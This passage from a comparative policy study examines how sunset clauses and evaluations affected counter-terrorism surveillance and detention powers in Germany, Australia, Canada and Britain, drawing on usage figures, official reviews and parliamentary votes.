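Germany's federal government evaluated the powers itself, using the services' records up to the end of 2004 (Bundesregierung 2005). The table shows how often the domestic service had used each power and what happened to that power. An IMSI catcher imitates a phone mast so that nearby mobile phones reveal their identification numbers.

| Power of the domestic service | Orders by the end of 2004 | Government's advice in 2005 | Result by 2012 |
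|---|---|---|---|
| Telecommunications records | 52 | Keep | Kept, with changed conditions |
| Bank records | 29 | Keep | Kept, with a central search for accounts added |
| IMSI catchers | 21 | Keep | Kept |
| Airline records | 3 | Keep | Kept, with searches of booking systems added |
| Postal records | 0 | Consider dropping | Dropped |
| Bugging homes to protect agents working inside them | 0 | Keep | Dropped |

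The three services together made 99 requests for company records in three years. *Informationen zum Terrorismusbekämpfungsergänzungsgesetz* (2006), the interior ministry's note on the renewal bill, cites this figure as proof that the services had used the powers responsibly. The requests covered about 136 people if nobody was counted twice. The FBI has recently issued around 10,000 national security letters a year for similar records.

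The 2005 report explained low use in three ways. It attributed the small number of airline requests partly to the service's responsible attitude. It took the lack of postal requests to mean that there was no practical need for the power. Elsewhere it criticised the approval procedure, which often took several weeks, for limiting use.

Two powers with no recorded use also received opposite advice. The government admitted that experience had not shown any need for the bugging power, but wanted to keep it because an agent might one day be in danger. This may have been sensible, since an emergency power can be valuable even if nobody uses it for years. But if low use counts as evidence of restraint, and unused powers are kept as a precaution, usage figures can hardly ever be a reason to end a power.

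The report's treatment of IMSI catchers has a similar problem. The domestic intelligence service used the device 19 times and found an unknown phone in three of them. The government did not regard the other 16 uses as failures, because they had ruled out a suspicion that the target was using another phone. A negative result can help an investigation, but an evaluation that counts both results as successes needs another test, such as whether investigators changed their plans or could have learned the same thing by a less intrusive method.

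The evidence for the bank requests is better. Records from several charities showed money reaching Hamas organisations in the Middle East, and the government used the findings in proceedings to ban one of the charities. The evaluation gives examples for most of the powers the services had used, so the Humanistische Union, a German civil liberties group, overstated the problem when it complained that the evaluation had not mentioned what individual powers contributed to fighting terrorism. But the services chose the examples, and secrecy prevented outsiders from checking most of them.

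### The postal power

The government explained in 2005 that the domestic intelligence service could obtain postal records only when it already had grounds for full surveillance. The service therefore had no reason to ask for the records alone, and the government suggested that the Bundestag might drop the power.

The Bundestag instead kept the postal power and expanded it. Its *Plenarprotokoll 16/71* (2006) lists the final readings of the renewal bill on 1 December 2006. The resulting act of January 2007 extended the power to the other two services and lowered its threshold from evidence of a serious crime to indications of a serious danger. A separate provision let the services obtain postal customers' contract details whenever they needed them for their work.

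If the high threshold had been the obstacle, as the 2005 explanation held, lowering it should have produced some requests. But the second evaluation, which examined 2009, found no request for records of postal traffic and no use of the contract details against terrorism. The Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Bundesverfassungsschutzgesetzes* (2011), the bill for the second renewal, reports that the services had never used the traffic power before the end of 2009 and that its only later use did not concern terrorism.

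The 2011 bill abolished both postal provisions and cited the 2005 advice as a reason. It also abolished the unused bugging power. These are the clearest cases of a German evaluation ending a power, because the government's reasons can be traced from the usage figures to the repeal. Even so, the postal power remained in force for more than six years after the first advice to drop it. Germany still did better than the United States, where Congress kept renewing the apparently unused lone wolf power until it lapsed in 2020 for other reasons.

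The services lost almost nothing when the bill dropped the postal power. The bill kept every information power they had used regularly and widened two of them. An evaluation treated low use of the airline power as a reason to widen it. The domestic service had rarely been able to use this power because it seldom knew which airline a suspect was flying with, so the bill let the services search central booking systems. The government expected them to do this about 15 times a year.

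### How the evaluations changed the safeguards

The first two evaluations affected the conditions for using the powers more than whether the powers continued. In 2005 the government suggested looking for simpler procedures for the less intrusive requests. The 2007 act then removed the G 10 Commission's review of requests to banks and airlines, which had been one of the main checks on them. It also allowed the services to investigate violent extremism with no foreign connection and to obtain phone records without evidence of a serious crime.

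The 2011 act reversed part of this. The commission regained its review of bank and airline requests, and the services needed facts that justified assuming a serious danger, rather than mere indications of one. The act also cut the domestic service's storage limit for certain personal data back to ten years, from the fifteen set in 2002. The government restored the commission's role because the evaluation had found that bank and airline requests, especially with the new central searches, could intrude on people's rights about as much as requests for phone records. In criminal investigations and police work, intrusions this serious would usually need a judge's approval.

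The second evaluation also led to protections for customers whom the services asked about. Some banks had closed customers' accounts after a request from the domestic service, and money transfer firms had blocked others. Customers could therefore lose an account before anyone had shown that they had done anything wrong, a harm that a count of requests would not reveal. The act banned companies from penalising customers solely because of a request, and required the services to tell companies that a request did not imply wrongdoing.

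Heinrich Wolff, a constitutional lawyer, had assessed some of the main provisions for the second evaluation, focusing particularly on their effects on people's rights. His involvement may explain why safeguards received more attention than in 2005. The change of government may also explain it, since the FDP had replaced the SPD in the coalition. In opposition, the FDP had introduced a Bundestag motion, *Evaluierung des Terrorismusbekämpfungsgesetzes präziser gestalten*, which called for a more precise evaluation of the 2002 act. The two explanations are hard to separate because there is only one such renewal to examine.

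### The dispute over independence

The 2007 act required the government to involve an academic expert appointed with the Bundestag's agreement. The consultancy Rambøll won the tender to advise on methods, and the interior committee approved the choice in June 2009. The Humanistische Union objected that Rambøll had often worked for the interior ministry and had based its draft on questionnaires that the intelligence services filled in. The government classified the draft in June 2010.

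In *Etikettenschwindel, Unschärfen und kreative Gesetzesanwendung*, the Humanistische Union (2011) criticised the ministry's final evaluation for adopting the security agencies' point of view, from which all the new powers looked useful. It also argued that general statements about a continuing terrorist threat had replaced a debate about whether each power was necessary. The first complaint is slightly exaggerated, because the government did abandon the postal and bugging powers. The second matters more, because a power can produce useful information and still be unnecessary if the services could have obtained it less intrusively.

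The SPD, the Greens and the Left also criticised the evaluation in the interior committee. The SPD said the evaluation had not been independent and so had not met the law's requirements. But the party also praised the legislation as a system that was visibly learning, and voted for the bill. The Greens thought nobody had shown the powers to be necessary.

The governing parties replied that the bill kept important powers while making their conditions more precise and protecting rights better. In 2005 the government had also pointed out that no court had overturned an order, and that the ministry and the G 10 Commission had together rejected three of 124 applications. The lack of successful lawsuits is weak evidence, because almost nobody knew they had a reason to sue. By the end of 2004 the domestic service had received permission to notify people in only two cases and had postponed notification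 in 31. The few rejections could mean that the applications were sound or that the checks were lenient.

The 2011 act tried to improve the next evaluation by requiring it to compare the frequency and effects of intrusions into people's rights with factual evidence of the powers' effectiveness against terrorism. The interior ministry commissioned the Institut für Gesetzesfolgenabschätzung und Evaluation, a research institute in Speyer, to do the work. The institute concluded in April 2015 that the provisions had generally proved their worth.

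A Deutscher Bundestag paper reports that the government agreed with the researchers that the services had used the powers responsibly and gained important information. The Deutscher Bundestag's *Gesetz zur Verlängerung der Befristung von Vorschriften nach den Terrorismusbekämpfungsgesetzen* (2015) records the vote for renewal on 5 November 2015. The bank, airline and telecommunications powers continued, as did the use of IMSI catchers. Better evaluation terms therefore did not end any of the main powers, but this may be because the powers were useful.

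One comparison suggests that a deadline helps to get an evaluation done. All four evaluations of the intelligence powers were ready before the deadline. A separate act gave the federal police new counter-terrorism powers from January 2009 and required an evaluation after five years. No deadline was close in November 2014, and the interior minister was only then asking the Bundestag to start approving an expert, more than ten months after the five years had passed, according to the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages.

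### Permanence in 2020

The fourth evaluation left the least time for debate. The Bundesregierung's *Evaluationsbericht nach Artikel 5 des Gesetzes zur Verlängerung der Befristung von Vorschriften* (2020) appeared as a Bundestag paper on 6 October. The bill to make the powers permanent followed on 27 October, and the interior committee held a hearing on 2 November and reported the next day. The Bundestag passed the bill unchanged on 5 November (Deutscher Bundestag, *Gesetz zur Entfristung von Vorschriften zur Terrorismusbekämpfung*, 2020).

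The Humanistische Union (2020) complained that the interior ministry was evaluating itself, but this may be too simple. *Terrorismusbekämpfung in Deutschland* (Piesker, Vallée and Ziekow, 2021), a 204-page evaluation published in Speyer, is probably a version of the ministry's evaluation, which would mean that outside researchers did much of the work. The group's complaint about speed is stronger, because members of the Bundestag had three days after the hearing to consider the experts' evidence. The deadline was still two months away, and the Bundestag could have extended the powers briefly to allow more time.

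The group also claimed that the original law passed only because it had a time limit and a promised evaluation. If so, the 2020 act removed the condition on which some members had accepted the powers. But the government had proposed the limit itself, so the bill's history does not show whether a permanent version would have failed.

In the Deutscher Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Inneres und Heimat* (2020), the interior committee argued that international and right-wing terrorism made it necessary to keep the powers permanently, and noted that there had been four evaluations. The continuing threat is a reason to renew the powers, but it does not explain why they no longer needed a deadline. Repeated favourable evaluations are a better argument, because each one makes it less likely that the next will find a serious fault, but the services might start to use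 the powers differently, or new technology might make the same records more revealing.

The Deutscher Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Entfristung von Vorschriften zur Terrorismusbekämpfung* (2020) was a bill with only three articles. Two repealed the expiry clauses, and the third set the date the act took effect. None required another evaluation.

### The Constitutional Court and the overall survey

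Germany's Federal Constitutional Court has both restrained security laws and opened the way to new powers. In 2005 the government postponed a proposal to let the intelligence services find out which bank held a suspect's account, because a case on similar searches was pending. In June 2007 the court largely approved such searches, provided the law stated their purposes clearly. The government added the power in 2011.

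The Federal Constitutional Court did more than an evaluation to restrict the anti-terror database, which the police and intelligence services share. The evaluation reached the Bundestag in March 2013. The next month the court upheld the database's basic structure but found parts of it unconstitutional, and gave the legislature until the end of 2014 to correct them. The Bundestag amended the law in December 2014, using both the ruling and the evaluation, but only the ruling had required it to make changes.

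Neither the evaluations nor most court cases measure the combined effect of all surveillance laws. The *Stellungnahme zum Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Entfristung von Vorschriften zur Terrorismusbekämpfung* (2020), a statement to the interior committee, argued that a serious evaluation would have to measure it. For example, one law might give the police access to a person's phone records, a second might give an intelligence service their bank records and a third might cover their flights. Each law might look moderate in its own evaluation, but together they would give the state a detailed picture of the person's life.

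German lawyers call an assessment of the combined burden of surveillance powers an Überwachungsgesamtrechnung, or overall survey of surveillance. The idea comes from a March 2010 ruling on the storage of phone and internet records, in which the Constitutional Court told the legislature to consider what data the state could already obtain before requiring companies to store more. A government commission reviewed counter-terrorism law more broadly in 2013, but it concentrated on how the security agencies' tasks and powers overlapped.

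In 2021, a year after the Bundestag made the intelligence powers permanent, the coalition agreement of the SPD, Greens and FDP promised an overall survey. If such a survey finds one of those powers unnecessary, the power will continue unless the Bundestag repeals it.

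## Australia's questioning and detention powers

Germany commissioned a new evaluation each time its counter-terrorism powers came up for renewal. Australia has a permanent reviewer, the Independent National Security Legislation Monitor, who reports on the country's counter-terrorism laws and can read secret files. In 2012 the first monitor recommended abolishing a power to detain people for questioning. Parliament abolished it in December 2020. By then, Parliament had extended the power three more times and a minister had extended it once.

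### What Parliament granted in 2003

In June 2003 Parliament gave the Australian Security Intelligence Organisation (ASIO), the domestic intelligence service, its first power to question people against their will. ASIO needed reasonable grounds to believe that the questioning would substantially help it collect important intelligence about a terrorism offence, but it did not have to suspect the person of a crime. For example, if a student's flatmate was buying chemicals for a bomb, ASIO could make the student answer questions about the flatmate. Refusing to answer was an offence.

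ASIO could seek two kinds of warrant. A questioning warrant required a person to appear for questioning immediately or at a set time. A questioning and detention warrant let police take the person into custody first and hold them until questioning ended, for up to seven days. ASIO could seek detention only if the person might otherwise warn a suspect, fail to appear or destroy evidence. The Law Council of Australia's *ASIO's extraordinary detention powers extended until March 2021* (2020) says that the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand had no equivalent power.

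*Certain Questioning and Detention Powers in Relation to Terrorism* (Gyles, 2016), a review by the second monitor, explains how ASIO obtained a warrant. ASIO's head needed the attorney-general's consent and then a judge's approval. Another senior legal figure, normally a retired judge, supervised the questioning. The inspector-general who oversees the intelligence agencies could attend, and questioning had to stop if the inspector-general raised a concern that it was improper. Officials could monitor conversations between the person being questioned and their lawyer. The lawyer could interrupt the questioning only to ask for clarification of an ambiguous question.

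Later in 2003 Parliament made it a crime, punishable by up to five years in prison, to reveal that a warrant existed while it was in force. Revealing operational information remained a crime for two years after the warrant expired. People ASIO had questioned could complain to the inspector-general but could not freely describe the experience in public, so outsiders relied heavily on official reviews to learn how the powers worked.

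### The bargain over the sunset clause

The government's first bill, introduced in March 2002, would have let ASIO hold people for 48 hours without a lawyer and then obtain another warrant, so detention could have continued indefinitely. *The Dangers of Sunsets in National Security* (Blackbourn and McGarrity, 2016) reports that the bill would have applied to children as young as ten. The parliamentary committee that oversaw the intelligence agencies received more than 150 submissions against the bill. The government accepted ten of the committee's 15 recommendations, but the parties could not agree on the rest, and the bill failed in December 2002 after an all-night sitting.

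A new version passed six months later. The government had said it did "not believe that a sunset clause is appropriate", but it added a three-year limit to win the opposition's support, according to the Parliamentary Library's *Bills Digest No. 3, 2025-26* (2025). The opposition leader, Simon Crean, called the three years a "test run".

The government also raised the minimum age to 16 and allowed limited access to lawyers, so the deadline may not have won the votes. But the government disliked sunset clauses and probably would not have accepted one unless it needed those votes.

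Parliament passed 54 acts on terrorism in the decade after September 2001, but McGarrity, Gulati and Williams (2013), in *Sunset Clauses in Australian Anti-Terror Laws*, found only two federal anti-terrorism laws with sunset clauses. They examined whether the clauses had improved scrutiny before enactment and led to rigorous review afterwards. They note that some critics see a sunset clause as a "spoonful of sugar" that helps bad laws pass, a phrase Blackbourn and McGarrity later applied to ASIO's powers.

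Sunset clauses seem to have become more common since then. In his speech *Intelligence Legislation*, the opposition's home affairs spokesman described a pattern over about ten years of adding them to the more contentious national security bills (Hastie, 2025).

### Eight deadlines

The table mostly follows a history of the powers written by the Parliamentary Joint Committee on Intelligence and Security, which succeeded the committee that reviewed the first bill. The Parliamentary Library counts five extensions up to 2020, but its list omits the one a minister made in September of that year.

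| Deadline | Extended in | New deadline | Latest review | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2006 | 2006 | July 2016 | Parliamentary committee, 2005 | Explicit right to a lawyer |
| July 2016 | October 2014 | September 2018 | Monitor, 2012, and a short committee inquiry, 2014 | Questioning no longer had to be a last resort |
| September 2018 | 2018 | September 2019 | Monitor, 2016, and committee, 2018 | Nothing |
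| September 2019 | 2019 | September 2020 | No new full review | Nothing |
| September 2020 | September 2020, by a minister | March 2021 | No new full review | Nothing |
| March 2021 | December 2020 | September 2025 | Committee inquiry into the bill, 2020 | Detention warrants abolished, questioning powers widened |
| September 2025 | September 2025 | March 2027 | Brief committee inquiry, 2025 | Nothing |
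| March 2027 | August 2026 | Three years after the new act takes effect | Committee, February 2026 | More subjects for questioning |

The powers never lapsed. Four of the eight extensions changed only the expiry date, and three of those gave the government time to prepare or pass a replacement for the detention regime.

In 2006 the government set a ten-year term, although the committee had recommended five. From 2014 on, governments asked for longer terms than they got. In 2014 the government asked for another ten years, which would have moved the deadline to July 2026, but the committee persuaded it to accept September 2018. In 2020 it proposed ten years again and accepted five. In 2025 a different government proposed making the questioning power permanent, then accepted a three-year limit.

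The extension of September 2020 relied on a pandemic law passed that year, so it did not need a new act. The law let ministers postpone sunset dates falling on or before 15 October by up to six months. The Minister for Home Affairs' *Explanatory Statement* (2020) said that the pandemic had delayed the bill to replace the powers, and that both questioning and detention might otherwise end "inadvertently". The powers would continue unless either house cancelled the minister's decision. They included a detention power that the government had already proposed to repeal.

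### How often ASIO used the warrants

| Years ending 30 June | Questioning warrants | Questioning and detention warrants |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 to 2006 | 15 | 0 |
| 2007 to 2009 | 0 | 0 |
| 2010 | 1 | 0 |
| 2011 to 2020 | 0 | 0 |
| 2021 and 2022 | 4 | Abolished in December 2020 |
| 2023 to 2025 | 0 | Abolished |

ASIO obtained three quarters of its 20 questioning warrants in the first three years. It never obtained a detention warrant, but this doesn't quite prove that it never detained anyone. Barker, Ayoub and colleagues point out in *Bills Digest No. 9, 2020–21* that the official supervising an ordinary questioning warrant could also order a person's detention.

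Until 2014, ASIO could obtain a questioning warrant only if the attorney-general was satisfied that other ways of collecting the intelligence would not work. Parliament then replaced this last-resort test with a looser one, but ASIO obtained no questioning warrants in the next five years.

ASIO may have needed its own questioning power less because, from 2013, the national crime commission could use its compulsory questioning powers in terrorism cases. The commission carried out 77 such examinations by June 2016 and gave ASIO some of the transcripts. ASIO carried out none in that period. Gyles does not say how many of the people the commission examined ASIO would otherwise have questioned, so the figures do not show how much ASIO relied on the commission.

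### What the monitor can do

A 2010 act created the monitor's office. The monitor assesses whether counter-terrorism laws contain enough safeguards, remain necessary and are proportionate to the threat, and also checks whether agencies have used special powers for unrelated purposes. Gyles found no evidence that they had.

The monitor can compel agencies to provide information and can hold private hearings. Bret Walker, the first monitor, examined the file on every questioning warrant. This gave his review a stronger basis than the first German evaluation, which relied on examples the intelligence services had chosen. The monitor reports to the prime minister, and unclassified reports go to both houses of Parliament, so a government cannot easily withhold unwelcome conclusions.

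Neither the government nor Parliament has to follow the advice. They sometimes do, as when the government accepted Gyles's recommendations from a separate review of a law restricting what journalists could disclose about secret ASIO operations.

Walker's report of December 2012 found ASIO's questioning warrants effective and their safeguards "impressive". It found the detention warrants unnecessary, because less restrictive methods could achieve the same purpose and nobody had shown Walker a real or hypothetical case in which detention would be the only option.

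In the rest of the report, Walker made nine recommendations on the questioning power, and by 2016 Parliament had adopted three. Six would have limited the power, but Parliament adopted only one of those, a narrow change concerning lethal force. It adopted two of the other three, which ended the last-resort test and widened the offences for obstructing a warrant.

### Eight years from advice to repeal

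The government kept the detention power in October 2014 despite Walker's advice. It cited the threat from Iraq and Syria, where the Islamic State was gaining ground, and said agencies needed every available tool. Parliament passed the bill in just over five weeks. The act required the next monitor to review the powers again by September 2017 and the intelligence committee to do so by March 2018.

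Blackbourn and McGarrity called this "forum shopping". They expected several reviewers to reach conflicting conclusions, which would let Parliament choose whichever advice suited the major parties. They also predicted that the decision on whether to continue the powers would almost certainly be political.

The reviewers agreed about detention, however. In October 2016 Gyles recommended abolishing it and said that "successive extensions" should end. The intelligence committee, which included government and opposition members, unanimously reached the same conclusion in March 2018. It also asked the government to introduce a replacement for the whole scheme by the end of that year.

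The opposition's legal affairs spokesman said in a speech, *Australian Security Intelligence Organisation Amendment Bill 2020* (Dreyfus, 2020), that the government took more than a year to acknowledge those recommendations and more than two to introduce a bill. The committee had suggested a one-year extension to allow for drafting. Parliament then granted a second year, and the minister added six months.

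Parliament could have let the detention power lapse sooner and kept the questioning power. Gyles had suggested letting the act's detention provisions expire on their sunset date. A short act could have renewed only the rest, though the committee thought police might then need a new way to bring reluctant people in for questioning.

### Why detention ended

ASIO had never used a detention warrant, which made the power easier to repeal in 2020. But it had not used one by 2006 or 2014 either, and Parliament kept the power both times, so some other change must explain the repeal.

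The monitor's reviews are probably part of the explanation. In 2005 the parliamentary committee supported continuing the powers as a whole but rejected making them permanent. Walker later had access to every warrant file and seven more years of experience, and found no case for detention. A review for Australia's federal and state governments also recommended repeal, according to City Hub's *Minister moves to extend detention powers* (2020). By 2018 the government would have had to reject the advice of two monitors and its own members on the intelligence committee to keep the power permanently.

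The deadline probably affected the timing. If Parliament had granted the ten years the government wanted in 2014, the committee's next compulsory review would not have been due until January 2026. The shorter term brought that review forward by almost eight years, and the 2018 report led to the repeal bill. But a monitor could have reviewed the powers without any deadline, as Walker did, and five extensions passed before the power ended. The best explanation is that the monitor made detention hard to defend, and the shorter deadline made the committee and the government address the problem.

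The bill also gave ASIO several changes it wanted. It extended questioning from terrorism offences to espionage, foreign interference and other politically motivated violence, lowered the minimum age from 16 to 14, and allowed the attorney-general to issue warrants without a judge. It also let police apprehend people and take them straight to questioning, which some critics, including the Australian Human Rights Commission, regarded as a form of detention. Detention for up to seven days ended, but the new apprehension power preserved part of its function.

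This is modest evidence that a standing reviewer can help to end a power. Walker's advice eventually helped to end a power that ASIO had never used, but it had much less effect on the questioning power, which ASIO valued. Germany's evaluations similarly ended unused powers but kept the ones that the intelligence services regularly used.

### The questioning power since 2020

The new questioning power was due to expire after five years, with a committee review after three. Gyles had thought the power would not need a sunset clause if Parliament modelled it closely on the crime commission's. The committee still wanted one, and Dreyfus said that the government's original ten-year proposal could "hardly be described as a sunset provision at all". He also promised that Labor would restore the judge's role if it won the next election. Labor won in 2022, but in February 2026 the attorney-general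 still issued the warrants alone.

The three-year review began in September 2023 and was unfinished when Parliament dissolved for an election in March 2025, leaving the new Parliament without a completed one. In late August the government asked the Parliamentary Joint Committee on Intelligence and Security to examine an 18-month extension of the power. The committee's *Review of the Australian Security Intelligence Organisation Amendment Bill (No. 1) 2025* (2025) records that the committee took no new evidence and reported within days. The extension passed on 4 September, three days before the power would have lapsed.

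A second bill would have removed the deadline. ASIO had asked only for another five years. The Department of Home Affairs wanted the power made permanent, with regular reviews, and the Human Rights Commission wanted it to lapse. The Parliamentary Joint Committee on Intelligence and Security's *Advisory report on the Australian Security Intelligence Organisation Amendment Bill (No. 2)* (2026) recommended passing the bill with some further safeguards. The committee's history of the power mentions no review by the monitor after 2016, so Parliament had no comparable independent assessment of how the 2020 version had worked.

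Some of the safeguards ended up in a weaker form. The committee wanted the act to give retired judges priority as supervisors and to require written reasons whenever a supervisor removed someone's lawyer. The Australian Government (2026) agreed in principle but proposed putting both rules in the written procedures for questioning instead. ASIO prepares those procedures and the attorney-general approves them, so a later government could change the rules without amending the act.

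In June 2026 the government dropped its plan to make the questioning powers permanent after opposition from the public and in Parliament, according to Sydney Criminal Lawyers' *ASIO's "Police State" Compulsory Questioning Regime Has Been Expanded* (2026). The bill passed on 20 August with a new three-year sunset clause. It also extended adult questioning to sabotage, the promotion of communal violence, attacks on the defence system and serious threats to Australia's borders. ASIO had told the committee's earlier inquiry that using the warrants for border security was neither necessary nor reasonable.

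ASIO can still question children as young as 14, though only about politically motivated violence. Parliament kept this power even though, according to Michael West Media, both ASIO and the Department of Home Affairs had called in 2024 for an end to the questioning of minors.

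## Powers that lapsed in Canada and Britain

Australia's Parliament has never let ASIO's questioning power lapse. Canada has had a power to arrest people before they commit a terrorist act, which its Parliament has let lapse three times and revived twice. British governments have ended several counter-terrorism powers since the 1970s, but seldom by letting a deadline pass, and they have often replaced them with similar ones.

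### Canada's two temporary powers

The Anti-terrorism Act of December 2001 gave Canadian police two powers foreign to the country's criminal law, which does not usually involve judges in investigations or let police detain people to prevent a crime.

In an investigative hearing, a judge could order someone who might know about a terrorism offence to attend, answer questions and hand over objects. Police needed the attorney general's consent to apply for the order. As Forcese explains, people could not refuse to answer on the grounds that they might incriminate themselves, but prosecutors could not use their answers, or any evidence the answers led to, against them except in a perjury case. In 2004 the Supreme Court upheld these hearings and extended the protection to immigration and extradition cases.

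Preventive arrest was formally called "recognizance with conditions". An officer needed reasonable grounds to believe that someone would carry out a terrorist act, and to suspect that arresting or restricting a particular person was necessary to prevent it. In an emergency, police could arrest the person without a warrant. They had to bring the person before a judge within 24 hours if one was available, and the judge could order detention for another 48 hours, so detention could usually last three days at most. After a full hearing, the judge could impose conditions for up to a year and imprison anyone who refused to accept them.

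The government agreed to put a deadline on these two powers but not on the rest of the act. In a Commons debate (openparliament.ca, 2001), an opposition member objected that the whole bill needed a sunset clause. The opposition had also asked for an independent commissioner to report on the law every year, but the government offered annual reports on only those two powers.

The deadline therefore applied to the powers that had alarmed people most in 2001, which were not necessarily the most legally flawed. By 2008, lower courts had found fault with the act's definition of terrorist activity, a secrecy offence and rules on secret evidence, none of which had a deadline. The Supreme Court had upheld one of the two temporary powers.

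The table shows what happened to both powers.

| Date | Investigative hearings | Preventive arrest |
|---|---|---|
| December 2001 | Created | Created |
| March 2007 | Lapsed | Lapsed |
| July 2013 | Revived | Revived |
| October 2018 | Lapsed | Lapsed |
| June 2019 | Repealed | Revived with a stricter test |
| June 2024 | | Lapsed |

Preventive arrest lapsed at all three of its deadlines, but it was in force for about 15.5 of the 22.5 years from 2001 to 2024. Canada's sunset clauses therefore look far more effective if judged by how many deadlines ended the power than by how many years it was in force.

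### The vote of February 2007

By early 2007 police had not used preventive arrest, and no investigative hearing had taken place. A judge had ordered a hearing about the 1985 Air India bombing, and that order led to the Supreme Court's ruling, but the hearing never went ahead.

In October 2006 the majority of a Commons subcommittee reviewing the two powers recommended extending them to 31 December 2011 and reviewing them again before any further extension, according to a later debate on openparliament.ca. The majority also recommended limiting investigative hearings to future offences, which would have prevented their use in the Air India case. All the Liberal and Conservative members supported the extension. The Bloc Québécois and New Democratic Party (NDP) members wrote a minority report asking for both powers to be removed quickly, as one of them told the Commons in a speech on openparliament.ca.

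The Liberals had created the powers while in government, but by February they were in opposition and divided. Some who had championed them in 2001 still wanted to keep them, while others now thought the powers should end. The party decided to oppose the extension.

The Commons rejected the extension on 27 February 2007 by 159 votes to 124, according to the Centre for Constitutional Studies' *House of Commons Votes Not to Extend Anti-Terror Provisions* (2007). The Liberals won with the support of the NDP and the Bloc, as JURIST's *Canada House of Commons blocks extension of anti-terror provisions* (2007) reports. Both powers expired on 1 March.

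If 18 of the 159 opponents had voted for the extension, it would have passed by one vote. The Liberals had about a hundred seats, so their change of position decided the result. It did so only because Stephen Harper's Conservatives had no majority and could not extend the powers on their own.

Neither power had ever been used, CBS News reported in *Canada Scraps 2 Anti-Terrorism Measures*. Disuse made the powers easier to give up but does not explain the vote, because the reviewers who recommended an extension also knew about it. In the debate, supporters of the powers talked more about what the police might lose in future, particularly in the Air India investigation.

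The sunset clause probably decided the outcome in 2007. An extension needed a resolution of both houses, so the Commons could end the powers alone by voting against the government's motion. Repealing permanent powers would have been much harder. The opposition parties would have had to agree on a bill, find time for it, and pass it through the Senate as well, where most members of the committee that reviewed the act wanted to keep the powers.

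When the powers lapsed, police lost less than the debate suggested, mainly the power to arrest a terrorism suspect without a warrant. A separate part of the Criminal Code still let a court impose similar conditions on a suspect through a peace bond, an order to keep the peace. Police could also detain the suspect while the court considered the bond if they had a warrant.

### The revival in 2013

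Within eight months, in October 2007, the government introduced a bill in the Senate to restore the powers. The Senate passed it on 6 March 2008, but the Commons never finished considering it, according to the bill's history on myparliament.ca. The government tried again in 2009 with a bill that had its own sunset clause (myparliament.ca, *Bill C-19*, 2009). That bill did not become law either, and the Conservatives still had no majority.

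The Conservatives won a majority in May 2011 and in 2012 introduced another bill to restore the powers. After two bombs exploded at the Boston Marathon on 15 April 2013, the government moved the bill up the parliamentary timetable, and it became law ten days after the bombing. The powers came back into force in July with a new five-year term.

The balance of parties therefore explains the revival as well as the lapse. The attack in Boston may have hastened the final vote, but the government had wanted the powers back since 2007 and already had enough votes to restore them. The powers were gone for more than six years, so even a study that followed them for five years after they lapsed would have missed the revival.

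After attacks in October 2014 killed two Canadian soldiers, Parliament made preventive arrest easier to use. Under the 2015 wording in the Government of Canada's *Criminal Code* (2015), an officer needed to believe only that a terrorist activity "may be carried out", and to suspect that an arrest or conditions were "likely to prevent" it. If police learned that two men were discussing an attack but had not chosen a target or bought any weapons, an officer would have struggled to meet the original test, which required grounds for believing that an attack would happen. The officer could more easily have met the 2015 test by showing that an attack might happen.

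The 2015 law also raised the usual maximum period of detention to seven days by letting a judge adjourn the case for 48 hours up to three times. Police still did not use the power. Germany's lower threshold for obtaining postal records had a similarly small effect. Making an unused power easier to use may not lead officers to use it if they have other ways to deal with a suspect.

### The lapses of 2018 and 2024

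By the next deadline the Liberals had a majority government and wanted to keep preventive arrest in a narrower form. Their bill to re-enact it, C-59, had not passed when the power expired on 25 October 2018. A motion recorded by openparliament.ca had provided for the possibility that the power would expire before C-59 could restore it.

The power lapsed for almost eight months. Bill C-59 became law on 21 June 2019 and restored the requirement that an arrest or conditions be "necessary to prevent" an attack, according to a Government of Canada report. The bill kept the looser requirement that an attack "may" happen, so the revived power was still broader than the one Parliament created in 2001.

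The same act repealed the power to hold investigative hearings, which had already lapsed under the same October 2018 deadline. The government's choice mattered more than the deadline, because it was already passing a counter-terrorism bill and decided to restore only one of the two powers. The bill would probably have repealed investigative hearings even if the power had been permanent.

To avoid late reviews like those of 2007, the 2019 act required a parliamentary committee to finish a comprehensive review of preventive arrest at least a year before the new deadline, so the government would have time to seek an extension. It also required the attorney general and the public safety minister to give reasons every year for continuing the power or letting it end.

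No committee began the review. The Department of Justice Canada's *Annual Report by the Attorney General of Canada Concerning Recognizance with Conditions* says that nobody proposed an extension in Parliament and that the power lapsed on 21 June 2024. Police had never used it. The attorney general still considered it "an important tool", and the report notes that restoring it would require amending the Criminal Code.

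The sunset clause played a larger part in the 2024 lapse of Canada's preventive arrest power than in any other Canadian or British case. No court had ruled against the power, the government had not changed, and no vote had gone against it. If the power had been permanent, it would almost certainly have stayed in force, because no minister or committee was trying to remove it. The government had no majority in 2024, but it never tested whether it could win a vote to keep the power.

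Nobody made the effort to extend preventive arrest in Canada because it was not being used. Australia's Parliament also reached its 2025 deadline without a finished review, but it extended ASIO's questioning power, which ASIO had used and wanted to keep. The Canadian minister's support for preventive arrest seems to have been too weak to lead to a motion to extend it.

The lapsed section still appears in the Criminal Code. The version in the Government of Canada's *Criminal Code* (2024) took effect in September 2024, more than two months after the lapse, and had not changed by June 2026. It sets out the arrest procedure and the conditions a judge may impose, including surrendering a passport or staying within a particular area. A different section ended the power, so someone who read only the lapsed one could easily think that police still had it.

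### Britain's temporary acts from 1974 to 2000

Britain's longest series of renewals began after bombs in two Birmingham pubs killed 21 people on 21 November 1974. Eight days later the Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act became law. It banned the Irish Republican Army (IRA) and let the home secretary exclude suspects from Great Britain, which could force some British citizens to live in Northern Ireland. Police could hold a terrorism suspect for 48 hours without charge, and for five more days with the home secretary's approval.

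The powers at first needed renewal every six months, and later every year. Parliament also passed new versions of the act in 1976, 1984 and 1989. A Labour government had introduced the powers, but in opposition the party voted against renewing them for more than ten years. The Conservative government always had enough votes to renew them.

The powers also survived a court ruling. In 1988 the European Court of Human Rights found that holding suspects for more than four days without bringing them before a judge breached the European Convention on Human Rights. The government kept the seven-day limit by formally opting out of that part of the convention, as the convention allows during a public emergency. A temporary power can therefore remain in place after a ruling against it if the government is willing to defend it and Parliament keeps renewing it.

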